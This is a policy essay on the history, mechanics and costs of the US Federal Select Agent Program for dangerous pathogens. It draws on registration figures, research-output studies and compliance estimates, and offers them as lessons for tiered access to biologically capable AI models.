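# What the regulation of dangerous pathogens teaches about tiered access to AI models with biological capabilities

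## What are select agents, and how does a laboratory get permission to hold them?

Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the United States government lists because they could pose a severe threat to human, animal or plant health. The list includes the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth disease virus and the toxin ricin. Anyone who wants to hold one needs a federal registration, and everyone with access to it needs individual approval after an FBI records check. Researchers use select agents to develop vaccines, treatments and diagnostic tests, so the government restricts access to them instead of banning them outright.

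AI developers face a similar problem. A biologically capable model is an AI model, general or specialised, whose help could matter to someone trying to cause biological harm. Some of these are biological AI tools, which are trained on biological data for tasks such as designing proteins or predicting their structure. Most people who want that kind of help are presumably doing ordinary biology, so instead of refusing everyone, a developer can offer tiered access, which means giving different users different capabilities or safeguards according to the risk and what it knows about each user. A developer can do this when people use the model through an API, an interface that sends their requests to a model on the provider's computers, but not when the model is open-weight, because anyone can then download its parameters and run it without the developer's involvement.

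To sort users into tiers, a developer has to find out who they are. The usual template is the know-your-customer check, in which a bank verifies a customer's identity and purpose. Whether these checks are worthwhile depends on uplift, which is how much a tool raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with not using it. Select agent rules have been in force since 1997, so there is a long record of what happens when a government tries to sort the users of dangerous but useful materials.

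### How the rules grew

In 1995 no law stopped a private person in the United States from buying plague bacteria. That May, Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man who had trained in microbiology and had links to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015) is close to an inside account, because Morse worked at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, and co-chaired the committee that drafted the government's response. The supplier told Harris that only an established laboratory could open an account, so he faxed false information on a forged letterhead, giving his home as the laboratory's address. The supplier opened the account without verifying the paperwork.

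When Harris phoned to complain that the vials had not arrived, the staff grew suspicious of the experiments he described and called CDC. Police later found the three vials, unopened, in the glove compartment of his car. Although acquiring the bacteria had been legal, he pleaded guilty to one count of wire fraud.

A review that the National Security Council started soon afterwards found that federal rules restricted dangerous plant and animal pathogens to qualified institutions and scientists, but that nothing similar covered the pathogens that infect people. In April 1996, in a section of the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act, Congress required the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), CDC's parent department, to list the most threatening agents and regulate their transfer while keeping them available for research and education. Officials chose the 42 agents and toxins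 on the first list from an existing export-control list. From 15 April 1997, anyone who shipped or received one of them had to register with CDC.

The rule covered only transfers, so a laboratory that already had anthrax bacteria but neither sent nor received any did not have to tell anyone.

That omission mattered in the autumn of 2001, when letters containing anthrax spores caused 22 cases of the disease and 5 deaths in the US. (The spores presumably came from a federal laboratory, which would make the attacker an insider, a person who misuses authorised access.) The FBI asked CDC for a list of every laboratory that held the bacterium, especially the Ames strain, which scientists had identified in all the victims. CDC could name the laboratories that had moved the agent since April 1997, but by Morse's account the list was probably incomplete, because no rule had ever required laboratories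 to report possessing it.

Congress passed two laws in the following months. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 made it a crime for certain categories of "restricted persons" to ship, receive or possess a select agent, and for anyone to possess a biological agent of a type or in a quantity that no peaceful purpose could justify. The Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of June 2002 extended the registration requirement, which already covered transfers, to possession and use. It also gave the government power to inspect laboratories, and required the Attorney General to screen individuals and the Department of Agriculture (USDA) to draw up its own lists for animal and plant diseases.

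HHS issued an interim rule in December 2002 and had to amend it in November 2003 so that laboratories and individuals could hold provisional approvals while security checks were unfinished. The final rule appeared in the Federal Register as *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2005). By then CDC and USDA's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) were running the system jointly as the Federal Select Agent Program. CDC regulates agents that threaten people, APHIS regulates those that threaten animals or plants, and the two share responsibility for "overlap" agents, such as the anthrax bacterium, that threaten both people and animals.

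The agencies must review their lists every two years. The 1996 criteria for human pathogens were the effect of infection on health, how contagious the agent is, and whether vaccines or treatments exist. *Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act of 2002; Biennial Review and Republication* (2024) describes another test, which Congress added for the agricultural lists in 2018. APHIS must consider whether listing an agent would hold back research on the disease so much that the harm substantially outweighs the risk of leaving it off.

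Laboratories that hold a newly listed pathogen must register or give it up, as the case of the SARS coronavirus shows. When CDC first proposed listing the virus in 2009, all ten commenters objected, mainly because they thought the burden would drive expert researchers away and leave the public less safe. In a later round, three commenters supported the listing, citing the virus's lethality and its history of infecting laboratory workers. CDC agreed with them in *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012). It knew of 119 entities with the virus, of which 77 were already registered for some select agent. It thought 38 of the other 42 might still have the virus or its genetic material. Each could transfer the material to a registered entity, destroy it and report the destruction, or register. They had two months from the rule's publication to notify CDC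 of what they held, and six to meet every requirement.

### Getting a registration

The program licenses institutions, such as universities, companies and state public health laboratories, which it calls registered entities. An entity applies by submitting Form 1 to CDC or APHIS, depending on the agents it wants. On the form, it describes the facility, names the agents, lists the people who will have access, and states what work they will do and in which rooms.

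It must also name a responsible official, who answers to the government for the entity's compliance. In *Challenges and Practices in Building and Implementing Biosafety and Biosecurity Programs*, Jonsson, Cole and colleagues (2013), who ran high-containment university laboratories, describe an official or deputy who checks the physical inventory every quarter and must contact CDC within 24 hours of a loss. Under *Registration and related security risk assessments*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, an entity that loses its responsible official can keep holding or using select agents only if it appoints a replacement whom the government has also screened.

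The screening is called a security risk assessment. Despite the name, it is an electronic records check. According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* on the subject, each person sends a form and a set of fingerprints directly to a unit of the FBI, the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment Group, which looks for anything that would make the applicant a restricted person. The U.S. Code, in *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, gives nine categories:

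- people under indictment for a crime that carries more than a year in prison
- people with a conviction for such a crime
- fugitives from justice
- unlawful users of controlled drugs
- foreigners who are in the United States illegally
- people with a formal finding of mental incapacity (the statute's term is "mental defective") or a past commitment to a mental institution
- nationals of countries that the State Department has designated as supporters of terrorism, unless they are permanent US residents, and anyone acting for those governments
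- people with a dishonourable discharge from the US armed forces
- members of terrorist organisations, and anyone acting for one

The FBI reports what it finds, and the Federal Select Agent Program decides whether to grant access. The program always refuses a restricted person. *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, another section of the Code of Federal Regulations, also lets the program refuse a person whom a federal law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of a terrorist crime, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of being a foreign agent. The program may also refuse anyone when that is necessary to protect public health and safety.

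Refusals are rare. In its annual report for 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program counted 18 restricted persons and 4,210 approvals. Between 2015 and 2023, the number of restricted persons ranged from 10 to 30 a year. Of the 18 in 2024, seven were in the country illegally and six had disqualifying convictions. Four people appealed, and all four lost.

Under these rules, anyone who could gain possession of an agent has "access" to it, so a cleaner who could open the freezer needs the same approval as the scientist who uses it. The laboratory can instead have an approved colleague escort the cleaner continuously, add extra locks, or move the agents elsewhere while the cleaner is in the room. An approval lasts three years at most. Someone approved at one entity can work at another without a second FBI check once the new entity has added them to its registration.

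While the FBI vets the people, inspectors from the Federal Select Agent Program visit the laboratory to verify what the entity wrote on Form 1 and to check whether its security, biosafety and emergency plans meet the rules. Once the entity has met every requirement, the program issues a certificate of registration. The time this takes varies widely. In 2024, the program approved one of the three new applications it received that year, along with one submitted in 2019. It issues inspection reports fairly quickly. In 2025, final reports took an average of 19 business days, and 88% met the program's 30-day target, according to a summary it published in June 2026.

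The certificate covers only the agents and activities it names, at one physical location, which may be a room, a building or a group of buildings. It lasts three years at most. The entity has to follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, even when it has none in stock, and it needs approval before making any substantive change. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments that required its review, and 551 of them changed the description of already approved work. Scientists probably notice this requirement more than any other part of the system, because changing the direction of a project can mean another government review.

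### Keeping it

The program must authorise each transfer of a select agent in advance, even between registered entities, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. The sender does not have to be registered, because the material may come from abroad or from a hospital that has just found it in a patient. In 2024 the program approved 231 transfers, 75 of them from unregistered senders, and 188 transfers took place.

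Registered entities and unregistered laboratories must immediately report every theft, loss or release of a select agent. A theft is an unauthorised taking, a loss is a failure to account for material, and a release is an exposure of a worker or an escape past the primary containment barrier. Even a vial that turns up an hour later counts as a loss.

Some experiments, called restricted experiments, need separate permission no matter how good the laboratory is. They include giving an agent resistance to a drug that doctors or vets rely on to control it, producing genetic material for the most lethal toxins, and combining elements of the two SARS coronaviruses. The program received two such requests in 2024, both about botulinum toxin, and approved them.

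Hospitals and diagnostic laboratories cannot choose what turns up in a specimen, so the rules conditionally exempt them from registration. A laboratory that identifies a select agent in a patient's sample must report it and, within seven days of the end of the patient's care, destroy the sample or send it to a registered entity. A laboratory that wants to keep the sample has to register. The program received 1,484 reports of identified agents in 2024. Based on the shares it gives for each agency, about 360 came from unregistered laboratories.

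The rules make no such allowance for material forgotten in a freezer. Since 2003 the program has received at least 100 reports from institutions that found select agents they were not registered to hold. Many were samples left by staff who had long since departed, and some had sat unused since decades before the rules existed, labelled with names that microbiologists no longer use. Unregistered possession violates the regulations even if nobody knew about the vial, although the criminal law applies only to a person who *knowingly* possesses the agent. In 2024 APHIS proposed amending the regulations to require reports of such finds explicitly and creating a separate form for them. So, two decades after Congress made registration compulsory, the government still lacks the complete list of holders that the FBI wanted in 2001.

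A restricted person who possesses a select agent faces up to ten years in prison. Anyone else who knowingly possesses one without registration faces up to five, as does anyone who transfers an agent to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. A registered entity that falls short of the requirements usually agrees to a corrective action plan, which the program monitors. The program can also suspend or revoke a registration, or refer the case for civil fines. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one entity, for inventory and record-keeping failures.

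The criminal law also had a gap for fourteen years, as the House Judiciary Committee described in *Effective Prosecution of Possession of Biological Toxins and Agents Act of 2019* (2019). In 2004 Congress defined the covered agents by citing section numbers in HHS's regulations. Three months later HHS rearranged those regulations and moved its own list, which included ricin, to a section that the statute did not cite. In 2017 police in Georgia found a substance in William Christopher Gibbs's car that tested positive for ricin, and prosecutors charged him with unregistered possession. A federal judge dismissed the indictment in September 2018 because the statute as written did not cover ricin. Congress fixed the reference in July 2019.

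### Tier 1

The 2005 rule applied the same controls to every agent on the list, from smallpox virus to agents that few people would think of as weapons. In 2009 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the federal government, recommended shortening the list or dividing it into tiers. It argued that blanket controls made legitimate research on the less dangerous agents difficult. The National Research Council, the research arm of the US national academies, heard another argument for tiers. Many select agents occur naturally in the United States, so locking up laboratory stocks of them brings limited benefit and may give a false sense of security. On this view, the strictness of the rules should depend on an agent's potential as a weapon.

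In July 2010, President Obama issued Executive Order 13546, which directed HHS and USDA to designate a top tier, Tier 1, for the select agents with the greatest risk of deliberate misuse and the most significant potential for mass casualties or devastating effects on the economy, critical infrastructure or public confidence. It also directed them to consider shortening the select agent list. The order describes research with these agents as essential to national security and cites a concern that uneven inspections and security practices across federal departments had made compliance costly and complex enough to discourage it.

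A federal panel chose the Tier 1 agents in two steps. Biologists scored how much damage each agent could do, based on factors such as death rates, contagiousness and the availability of treatments. Then experts from the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and Justice scored how likely it was to be misused, including whether any state had ever made it into a weapon and whether any adversary had shown interest in it. Agents that scored high on both went into Tier 1. In 2012 the tier had thirteen agents, including Ebola virus, botulinum toxin, the agents that cause smallpox, anthrax and plague, and, among agricultural threats, foot-and-mouth disease virus. The program has since added one more.

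Some scientists found it strange that Tier 1 included bacteria that licensed antibiotics can treat but left out some deadly viruses with no known therapy. This is roughly what one would expect when medical danger is only half the score. The scientists also asked to see the panel's 20 criteria, and CDC agreed and published them with the final rule.

Commenters also objected that the new rules did little to reduce the burden on legitimate work. CDC replied that it had shortened the list, and the 2012 rule did remove or exclude 13 agents and toxins while adding three. But the requirements did not loosen for agents that stayed on the list outside Tier 1, and their holders took on some new duties that applied to everyone, such as written provisions for information security. The reform added a stricter tier on top of the old rules, which was less than the people who asked for stratification had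 wanted.

Every entity needs a written security plan based on a risk assessment of its site. It must keep agents in locked storage, away from the public parts of the building, and run a security drill at least once a year. *Security*, the relevant section of the Code of Federal Regulations, adds several physical requirements for Tier 1. At least three barriers must separate an intruder from the agent, each adding delay, and only approved people may be able to pass the last one. The entity must monitor at least one barrier to detect anyone who gets around the controls. An intrusion detection system must cover the registered rooms whenever they are unoccupied, and work outside normal hours requires specific approval from the responsible official or a deputy.

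Under the Federal Select Agent Program's *Security Plan Guidance*, a barrier can be a locked door, a locked freezer, or a guard or other trained person while they are physically present. Cameras, lighting and alarms do not count, because they can detect an intruder but cannot stop one. A typical arrangement is a card reader at the building entrance, another on the laboratory door, and a fingerprint lock on the freezer.

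The entity also has to determine how quickly help would arrive. Guards or police must reach the first barrier within 15 minutes of an alarm, or the barriers must be strong enough to hold an intruder until they arrive. The program took the 15-minute figure from Defense Department standards for protecting high-consequence assets. It encourages entities to talk to the local police beforehand, since officers who are used to false alarms may treat a laboratory alarm as an ordinary property crime. The requirements are stricter for foot-and-mouth disease virus and rinderpest virus, which threaten livestock: four barriers, armed guards on site around the clock, and a response within five minutes.

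Locks do not stop misuse by people who have authorized access. Tier 1 entities must therefore also carry out suitability assessments, in which the institution itself judges whether a person can be trusted with the agent, both before and during their access.

At the end of 2024, the system had 230 registered entities and 8,902 approved people (Federal Select Agent Program, 2025). Universities and colleges made up 36% of the entities, state and local government laboratories 29%, companies 17%, federal laboratories 13% and private non-profit organisations 5%. Of the 230 entities, 119 (52%) were registered for at least one Tier 1 agent, and this share has averaged around half since 2015. Only about a fifth of the listed agents are in Tier 1, but many laboratories want to study them, so the stricter rules apply to a much larger share of entities than of agents.

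## Did the rules drive laboratories and scientists out of the field?

At the end of 2012, by Morse's account, more than 400 facilities held a registration and at least 13,171 people had approval to work with select agents. By 2024, registrations had fallen by at least 42% and the number of approved people by at least 32%. Scientists had warned that the burden of the rules would drive their colleagues away, and more than one prominent researcher publicly said they would quit rather than comply. But several other things could have shrunk the program, and research on select agents grew in the first years after 2002, when one would expect the biggest exodus.

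### Counting registrations

Nobody knows how many laboratories held select agents before registration became compulsory. The closest figure comes from the interagency committee that drafted the 2002 rule. It found 1,653 laboratories with listed agents or toxins, according to The Scientist's *Sweeping controls on select agents*, when some safety experts had expected the rule to cover 200 to 250. Comparing that figure with the 400 registrations of 2012 doesn't show how many laboratories left the field, because the program registers institutions, and one university registration can cover many laboratories.

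The figures after 2012 are better. Zimmer's *Security Lapses in Handling of Deadly Pathogens* reports a total of 276 in October 2017 from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress. The other totals from 2015 onwards come from the Federal Select Agent Program, which describes a general downward trend since that year, despite gains of one entity in 2022 and four in 2024.

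| Date | Registered entities | Approved people |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2012 | more than 400 | at least 13,171 |
| 2015 | 291 | – |
| October 2017 | 276 | – |
| End of 2023 | 226 | – |
| End of 2024 | 230 | 8,902 |

Registrations fell fastest at first, by more than 109 between 2012 and 2015, or about 36 a year. The net loss over the next nine years was 61, or about seven a year. Part of this difference may be an artefact, since Morse's "facilities" may not be quite the same as the program's "entities". If the early drop is real, its timing suggests a link to CDC's 2012 revision of the rules, whose new security provisions took effect in April 2013. But that revision gave laboratories two different reasons to leave. It put new duties on everyone who stayed, and it removed some agents from the list, so anyone who held only those agents no longer had to register.

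Take valley fever, a lung disease that strikes about 50,000 people a year. John Galgiani, who directed a University of Arizona centre devoted to it, wanted to know why it had become epidemic in the south of the state. The government's clearance process brought this research to a halt, as Wilkie described in *Select-Agent Security Clearance Stymies Research*. The fungus that causes the disease was a select agent at the time, but by 2015, when Morse printed the current list, it had gone. A laboratory that worked only on this fungus could have dropped its registration and carried on more easily than before, and it would still count as one of the program's losses. (The latest changes to the list took effect in January 2025, too late to affect the table.)

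Funding could also account for a good part of the fall. Funding for this research rose sharply after the 2001 anthrax letters, and laboratories that took up select agents because grants were available would probably drop them when the grants ended, whatever the rules required. Institutions can also move several groups into one shared high-containment laboratory under a single registration. Or a group can switch to a weakened strain that the program has excluded from the rules, in which case the rules have changed the research without ending it.

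The reasons laboratories give for leaving are not much help in judging whether the rules drove them out. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 entities withdrew. The three that withdrew in 2024, two companies and an academic institution, said they no longer needed to possess or work with select agents. A laboratory that gave them up because of the money and time involved could truthfully say the same. Leaving is also hard to undo, because an entity must prove it has destroyed or transferred everything it held and must apply again from the beginning if it changes its mind.

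Few new institutions have replaced those that left. Over the decade 105 entities withdrew, but the total has fallen by only 61 since 2015, so at most about 44 new ones can have registered in those nine years, or fewer than five a year. Only three institutions applied in 2024. Twelve older applications were still pending, including two from 2019, and one of those two applicants gave up during the year. A five-year wait would deter most researchers, though some of the delay may be due to applicants who file before their laboratory is ready.

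### What happened to the research

The best evidence for the years before 2012 comes from publication records. Dias and colleagues (2010), in a project led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, analysed the scientific literature on the anthrax bacterium and Ebola virus before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. Their control was *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a common cause of hospital infections that is not a select agent. They excluded papers that the rules could not have affected, such as review articles, and tracked how many papers appeared each year, how many people wrote them, how many of those people were new to the field, and which institutions published together. If the rules had driven scientists out, anthrax and Ebola research should have shrunk, or at least lagged behind the control.

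The field grew under the rules. Annual publications rose markedly, and new scientists began working on the live pathogens, which did not happen in *Klebsiella* research. The number of institutions involved also rose, although the research team had expected work to concentrate in a few gatekeeper institutions, presumably the ones that could afford the security. Military laboratories collaborated with others more than before.

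Many of the newcomers did not stay. Turnover among authors rose in select agent research but not in the control. Morse suggests that some of the newcomers were graduate students who changed fields after finishing their degrees. That is plausible, but *Klebsiella* laboratories have graduate students too, so it explains the difference only if the boom drew in an unusually large share of them.

Delays may also have helped drive scientists out of the field. Lisa Hensley, a virologist at the US Army's infectious disease institute, said in *Biosecurity laws hobble research* that clearance for the institute's highest-containment laboratory took about a month in 1998. By the time of the Dias study, new arrivals waited six to nine months just to enter the lower-containment laboratory where training begins. The Army adds its own requirements, so a university might be quicker, but half a year is a large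 part of a junior scientist's contract.

The findings on foreign collaboration are mixed. Joint papers between American and foreign scientists became more common for Ebola, but less common for anthrax research that did not involve possessing live, virulent bacteria. Because the rules govern possession, they would be expected to reduce collaboration mainly in research that did involve it, so something else may have caused the decline. Casman nonetheless told Grant that American laboratories working on either pathogen were collaborating less with foreign ones, which does not fit the Ebola result.

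The team's telephone interviews suggest that collaboration became slower but no less common. Respondents said their partnerships had survived, and most thought collaboration had increased since 2002, but sending organisms abroad and getting visitors into the laboratory had become tedious. Hensley had spent nine months trying to obtain a sample of the Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever virus that killed an American soldier, whose body had gone to a German institute for study. Some of the trouble came from strict laws that other countries had passed. In an earlier survey by Sandia National Laboratories, in 2004 and 2005, just over a fifth of select agent researchers said the regulations were affecting their ability to collaborate.

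### Papers per million dollars

The result that attracted the most attention was about efficiency. Dias and colleagues took research funding figures from two databases of federal grants and calculated how many papers each million dollars produced. The last two columns below are calculated from their averages.

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Fall | Fall after dividing by the control's |
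|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7-fold | 3.7-fold |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3-fold | 1.5-fold |
| *Klebsiella* (control) | 26 | 17 | 1.5-fold | – |

The team reported a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research, which is the uncorrected fall. But *Klebsiella* research also produced fewer papers per dollar, by a factor of 26/17, and there were no select agent rules to blame for that. Something was making microbiology in general more expensive, so the fairer measure divides each fall by the control's:

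- anthrax: (17/3) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 3.7
- Ebola: (14/6) ÷ (26/17) ≈ 1.5

If anthrax research had followed the same trend as *Klebsiella* research, a million dollars would have produced about 11 papers after 2002, but it produced 3. For Ebola, the expected number is about 9 and the actual number is 6. These figures are rough. Rounding in the "3" alone means the ratio of expected to actual anthrax papers could be anywhere from 3.2 to 4.4.

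Even the corrected numbers mix the effect of the rules with other factors, because a control removes only what affected all three organisms. Morse points out that the study did not consider what kind of research the money paid for, the rising price of laboratory animals and primates, or the expense of animal studies in high containment. He also mentions that universities were charging more of their scientists' salaries to grants. The salary change presumably affected *Klebsiella* researchers too, in which case dividing by the control removes most of its effect. The animal costs are a bigger problem, because if much of the new money went into testing vaccines and drugs on animals, it would have produced few papers per dollar under any rules.

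The effects of the rules are hard to separate from those of the money, because the anthrax letters led to both at almost the same time. When funding for a small field jumps, papers per dollar would probably fall for a while even without new rules, since new laboratories have to buy equipment and train people before they publish. *Klebsiella* research had no such jump in funding.

The 2005 rule also does not easily explain why the corrected fall was so much larger for anthrax than for Ebola, because the rule applied the same controls to both. Publication counts cannot show the reason. Ebola laboratories may have had less to add because they already worked at the highest containment level, or anthrax may have received more of the sudden funding because it was the agent in the letters.

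The rules still burdened researchers. Some told Casman that paperwork had doubled the time their work took, and that research money was being spent on guards and cameras. Martin Hugh-Jones, who coordinated the World Health Organization's working group on anthrax, said it was "getting grossly impossible to do meaningful research". The rules surely account for some of the lost efficiency, but it is impossible to tell from the study how much. In the 2000s, the field seems to have become much more expensive to work in even as more people worked in it.

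### Lost collections

The destruction of microbial collections would be hard to see in either registrations or papers. The microbiologists Arturo Casadevall and David Relman suggested that when the rules came into effect, many curators destroyed their collections rather than register them. A curator might do this because a freezer of old strains is still subject to the rules even if it brings in no grants and stays shut for years, and sterilising the strains takes only an afternoon.

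Morse replies that the evidence for many of the supposed harms is anecdotal, and that more data is needed on the loss of collections. The Select Agent Program worked to find new homes for collections that institutions no longer wanted. Some collections had probably been disappearing already for lack of steady funding, and nobody knows how many. Morse also suggests that the cause may have been the increased cost of maintaining a collection under the rules, not the rules themselves. This is a weak defence, since the rules created the extra cost.

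The dispute probably can't be settled now, because no national inventory of these collections existed beforehand. Institutions still find forgotten vials in their freezers, so any purge was far from thorough. *Opportunity Cost Case Studies* (2018), which has the select agent rules as one of its two historical cases, proposes a framework for tracing a policy's direct costs to their indirect effects and then to the consequences for biodefense. It also recommends using the framework to guide data gathering, which for these collections would have had to start in 2002.

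### Fear of an honest mistake

Most of the researchers who stayed accepted government regulation. For *Survey Finds Biodefense Researcher Anxiety* (2009), Sutton emailed 509 leaders of funded biodefense projects in 2007 and 2008 and received 198 replies. Of those who answered, 93.4% said select agents should be regulated, and 76.3% asked for clearer requirements on compliance training. They were less impressed by some of the specific measures. About a quarter thought the inventory approach was not useful at all. They rated the background check higher, but only 16.7% ranked it the most effective of ten components.

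The people Sutton surveyed worried about breaking a rule by accident. When asked how concerned they were, on a scale from 1 to 5, about an inadvertent violation that would damage their careers, 64% chose 3 or higher. When asked about injury or death at work, 84% chose 3 or lower. The 64% figure doesn't justify Sutton's description of the anxiety about violations as "very high", because 3 is the midpoint of the scale and 60% of people answering at random would choose 3 or higher. The contrast between the two questions is more convincing, especially as many of these people work with extremely dangerous pathogens. So is the finding that 59% would use an anonymous hotline for legal questions. Texas Tech University, where Sutton taught law, set one up in 2008.

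The survey is limited as evidence of who left, because Sutton wrote only to people who still had biodefense funding. Scientists who had already quit over the rules were unlikely to be on the mailing list, and most people on it did not reply.

Sutton attributes the worry to uncertainty about the regulations and to "several high-profile civil and criminal matters". The most famous of these happened at Texas Tech itself, where in 2003 the plague specialist Thomas Butler reported that 30 vials of plague bacteria were missing from the laboratory. His report set off a national bioterrorism scare. Malakoff recounts that the government eventually charged Butler with 69 counts, including lying to investigators, moving plague bacteria without proper permits, tax fraud and diverting clinical trial payments from the university.

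The jury acquitted Butler of the central charge of lying and of most plague-related charges, but convicted him on 47 counts. The Fifth Circuit's *United States v. Butler* (2005) describes 44 of these as contract-related crimes, including theft, fraud and embezzlement. The other three were export violations involving a shipment of plague bacteria to Tanzania. The judge, who credited Butler's research with saving millions of lives, sentenced him to two years in prison out of a possible nine. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

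Nearly all of Butler's convictions were about money, so he is a poor example of a scientist jailed for a clerical slip. But the case began when he reported the missing vials. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Case of Thomas Butler* calls the government's pursuit of him heavy-handed. A colleague who agreed might well conclude that reporting a loss invites prosecutors to look through everything else. That belief would discourage reporting at least as much as research.

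### Who left and who stayed

No single type of institution seems to have fled. The relative shares of universities, companies, non-profits and government laboratories have been consistent since 2015, so each type must have lost something like a fifth of its registrations. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents did not leave faster than the rest either, as they have made up about half of all entities throughout. If the extra barriers, alarms and suitability assessments had been the main reason for leaving after 2015, that share ought to have dropped. (It may have dropped in 2013 and 2014, just after the requirements took effect, and the annual reports would not show it.)

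The difference between fields is clearer. The number of entities with CDC as their lead agency, most of which study human disease, fell from 251 in 2015 to 193 in 2024, or 23%. The number under APHIS, the agricultural regulator, fell from 40 to 37. Approved transfers of material also fell more at CDC (59%) than at APHIS (25%). Yet Morse describes the two departments' regulatory requirements as virtually identical. A decline in biodefense money, most of which presumably went to human pathogens, would explain the difference better than the rules do. But 40 entities is a small group, so the comparison is only limited evidence.

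Size probably mattered too. In 2012 there were about 33 approved people per registration, and in 2024 there were 39, so either small operations left or the remaining ones grew and merged. The figures for 2024 vary a great deal by type. (Some people have access at more than one entity, so the approvals add up to more than the number of individuals.)

| Type of entity | Entities | Access approvals | Approvals per entity |
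|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 31 | 2,763 | 89 |
| Private non-profit | 12 | 752 | 63 |
| Academic | 82 | 3,517 | 43 |
| Commercial | 39 | 1,221 | 31 |
| State and local government | 66 | 972 | 15 |

State and local laboratories are by far the smallest, and they have kept their share of registrations. This suggests that small size alone did not drive laboratories out, although many of these are public health laboratories that can hardly give up select agents, because they must be able to identify anthrax or plague when a suspicious sample arrives. The laboratories most likely to have left were those for which select agents were a sideline, such as a research group with a few old strains or a company whose contract had ended, and those whose only agent was removed from the list.

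The fall in registrations since 2015 is certain, and the earlier drop is probably real, though its size is uncertain. The rules very likely did not drive scientists out of anthrax and Ebola research in general during the 2000s, when the numbers of papers and authors both increased. Any estimate of how much of the later decline the rules caused is mostly guesswork, and will remain so unless someone asks the 105 entities that withdrew what had changed.

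## What did compliance cost, and who paid?

Laboratories that hold select agents pay for locks, alarms and background checks, their staff lose working time to paperwork and waiting, and some research is never done. The government's most recent estimates of these costs are low because they mostly cover the time it takes to fill in forms. The costs that laboratories report are much higher, but they come from surveys and interviews, often with people who had reason to complain.

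*Historical Case Studies for the Opportunity Cost Analysis*, by Berger, DiEuliis and colleagues, gives the fullest account of the laboratories' side. It was part of a 2018 project that proposed a framework for tracing a policy's indirect costs. Kavita Berger of the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific led the work, and her team talked to researchers, safety officers, public health and veterinary laboratories, and companies, mainly about the 2012 and 2017 rule changes. The sample was not representative, and the team did not try to total the costs or estimate how common each one was. When the team reports that "multiple" institutions did something, readers can be sure that it happened, but not how many institutions did it.

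### The government's estimates

In January 2024, CDC and APHIS proposed changes to the rules and had to analyse the economic effects. APHIS expected the costs to laboratories to be "very modest" and gave no dollar total. It estimated that updating a laboratory's security and safety plans would take between a few hours and a day, and that asking permission to transfer the products of a restricted experiment would take a few minutes, since laboratories would do so by ticking a box on an existing form.

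CDC (2024) estimated that all the paperwork under its regulations takes 3,655.5 hours a year. That is an average of about 15 hours for each of the 236 entities registered at the time. In a related notice, CDC estimated five hours for a registration application and said there is "no cost to the respondents other than their time".

One select agent researcher told Berger's team that administrative work took up as much as 20–25% of his time, or 400 to 500 hours in a 2,000-hour working year. Seven to nine people like him would spend as many hours as CDC estimated for the whole country. However, CDC counts only the time spent on its own forms, and most of the researcher's hours presumably went on internal records, plans and training. CDC's figure was probably too low even for the forms. According to *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention proposes enhanced reporting*, a second-hand summary,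 CDC later raised its estimate to 8,919 hours, partly to correct earlier underestimates.

The bigger omission is the cost of what laboratories were already doing. An analysis of this kind counts only what a new rule would add to current practice, so it leaves out the cost of the locks and alarms that earlier rules required. APHIS also expected no burden from turning its informal policies into regulations, since laboratories already followed them. But Berger and colleagues found that formally documenting compliance takes significant time even when the practice is already in place.

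APHIS was much less optimistic about costs when it argued for taking *Brucella* bacteria, which infect livestock, off the list. It wrote that very few laboratories have the resources for select agent research, because of the containment and facilities that the regulations require. It added that few couriers will carry the bacteria, which makes shipping prohibitively expensive for many laboratories, so they share fewer samples. The "very modest" costs in the same document don't strictly contradict this, since they are the costs of the amendments alone. A laboratory would care about the costs of the whole system.

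The agencies also concluded that the changes would affect hardly any small businesses, because they counted fewer than 4% of firms in the relevant industries as small. The columns in the table behind this figure appear to be swapped. It lists all 28,291 veterinary firms as large, meaning each takes in at least $8 million a year, but gives their combined receipts as $42.1 billion, an average of about $1.5 million each. Most registered entities are universities or government laboratories, so the mistake may not matter much in practice, but the analysis doesn't show that small firms can afford the rules.

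CDC wrote that the benefits of stronger safeguards greatly exceed the costs of compliance. Its example was the 2001 anthrax letters, which cost the Postal Service $2 billion in lost revenue and led to $3 billion of spending on decontamination and mail-sanitising equipment. But CDC's published summary gives no estimate of how much the rules reduce the chance of another attack, which the comparison depends on. If the rules cost $50 million a year, to pick a figure for illustration, they would have to prevent one $5 billion attack per century to pay for themselves, leaving aside the lives saved. They could well do that, but the only reason CDC gave to think so was the size of the loss.

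### Equipment and checks

The cost of the 2012 security requirements for Tier 1 agents depended on what a laboratory already had in place. Laboratories with Defense Department funding had met similar standards for years and paid little or nothing, while one university cited the intrusion detection system as a major expense. Veterinary diagnostic laboratories were worse off because their buildings, which are about 40 years old on average, would need substantial work.

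Maintaining the equipment costs about as much as buying and installing it, according to Berger and colleagues. They do not give a period, so that amount could be annual or the total over the equipment's lifetime. Either way, a grant that covers only the installation leaves the institution to fund a large cost itself.

Background checks and suitability assessments for Tier 1 staff can cost over $2,000 a person. Much of this probably goes on the institution's own assessment, which can involve its lawyers, personnel department and health service, as well as the local police. Some institutions add a yearly review by a psychiatrist. In 2012 the government shortened FBI approvals from five years to three, which means about two-thirds more renewals in a typical year.

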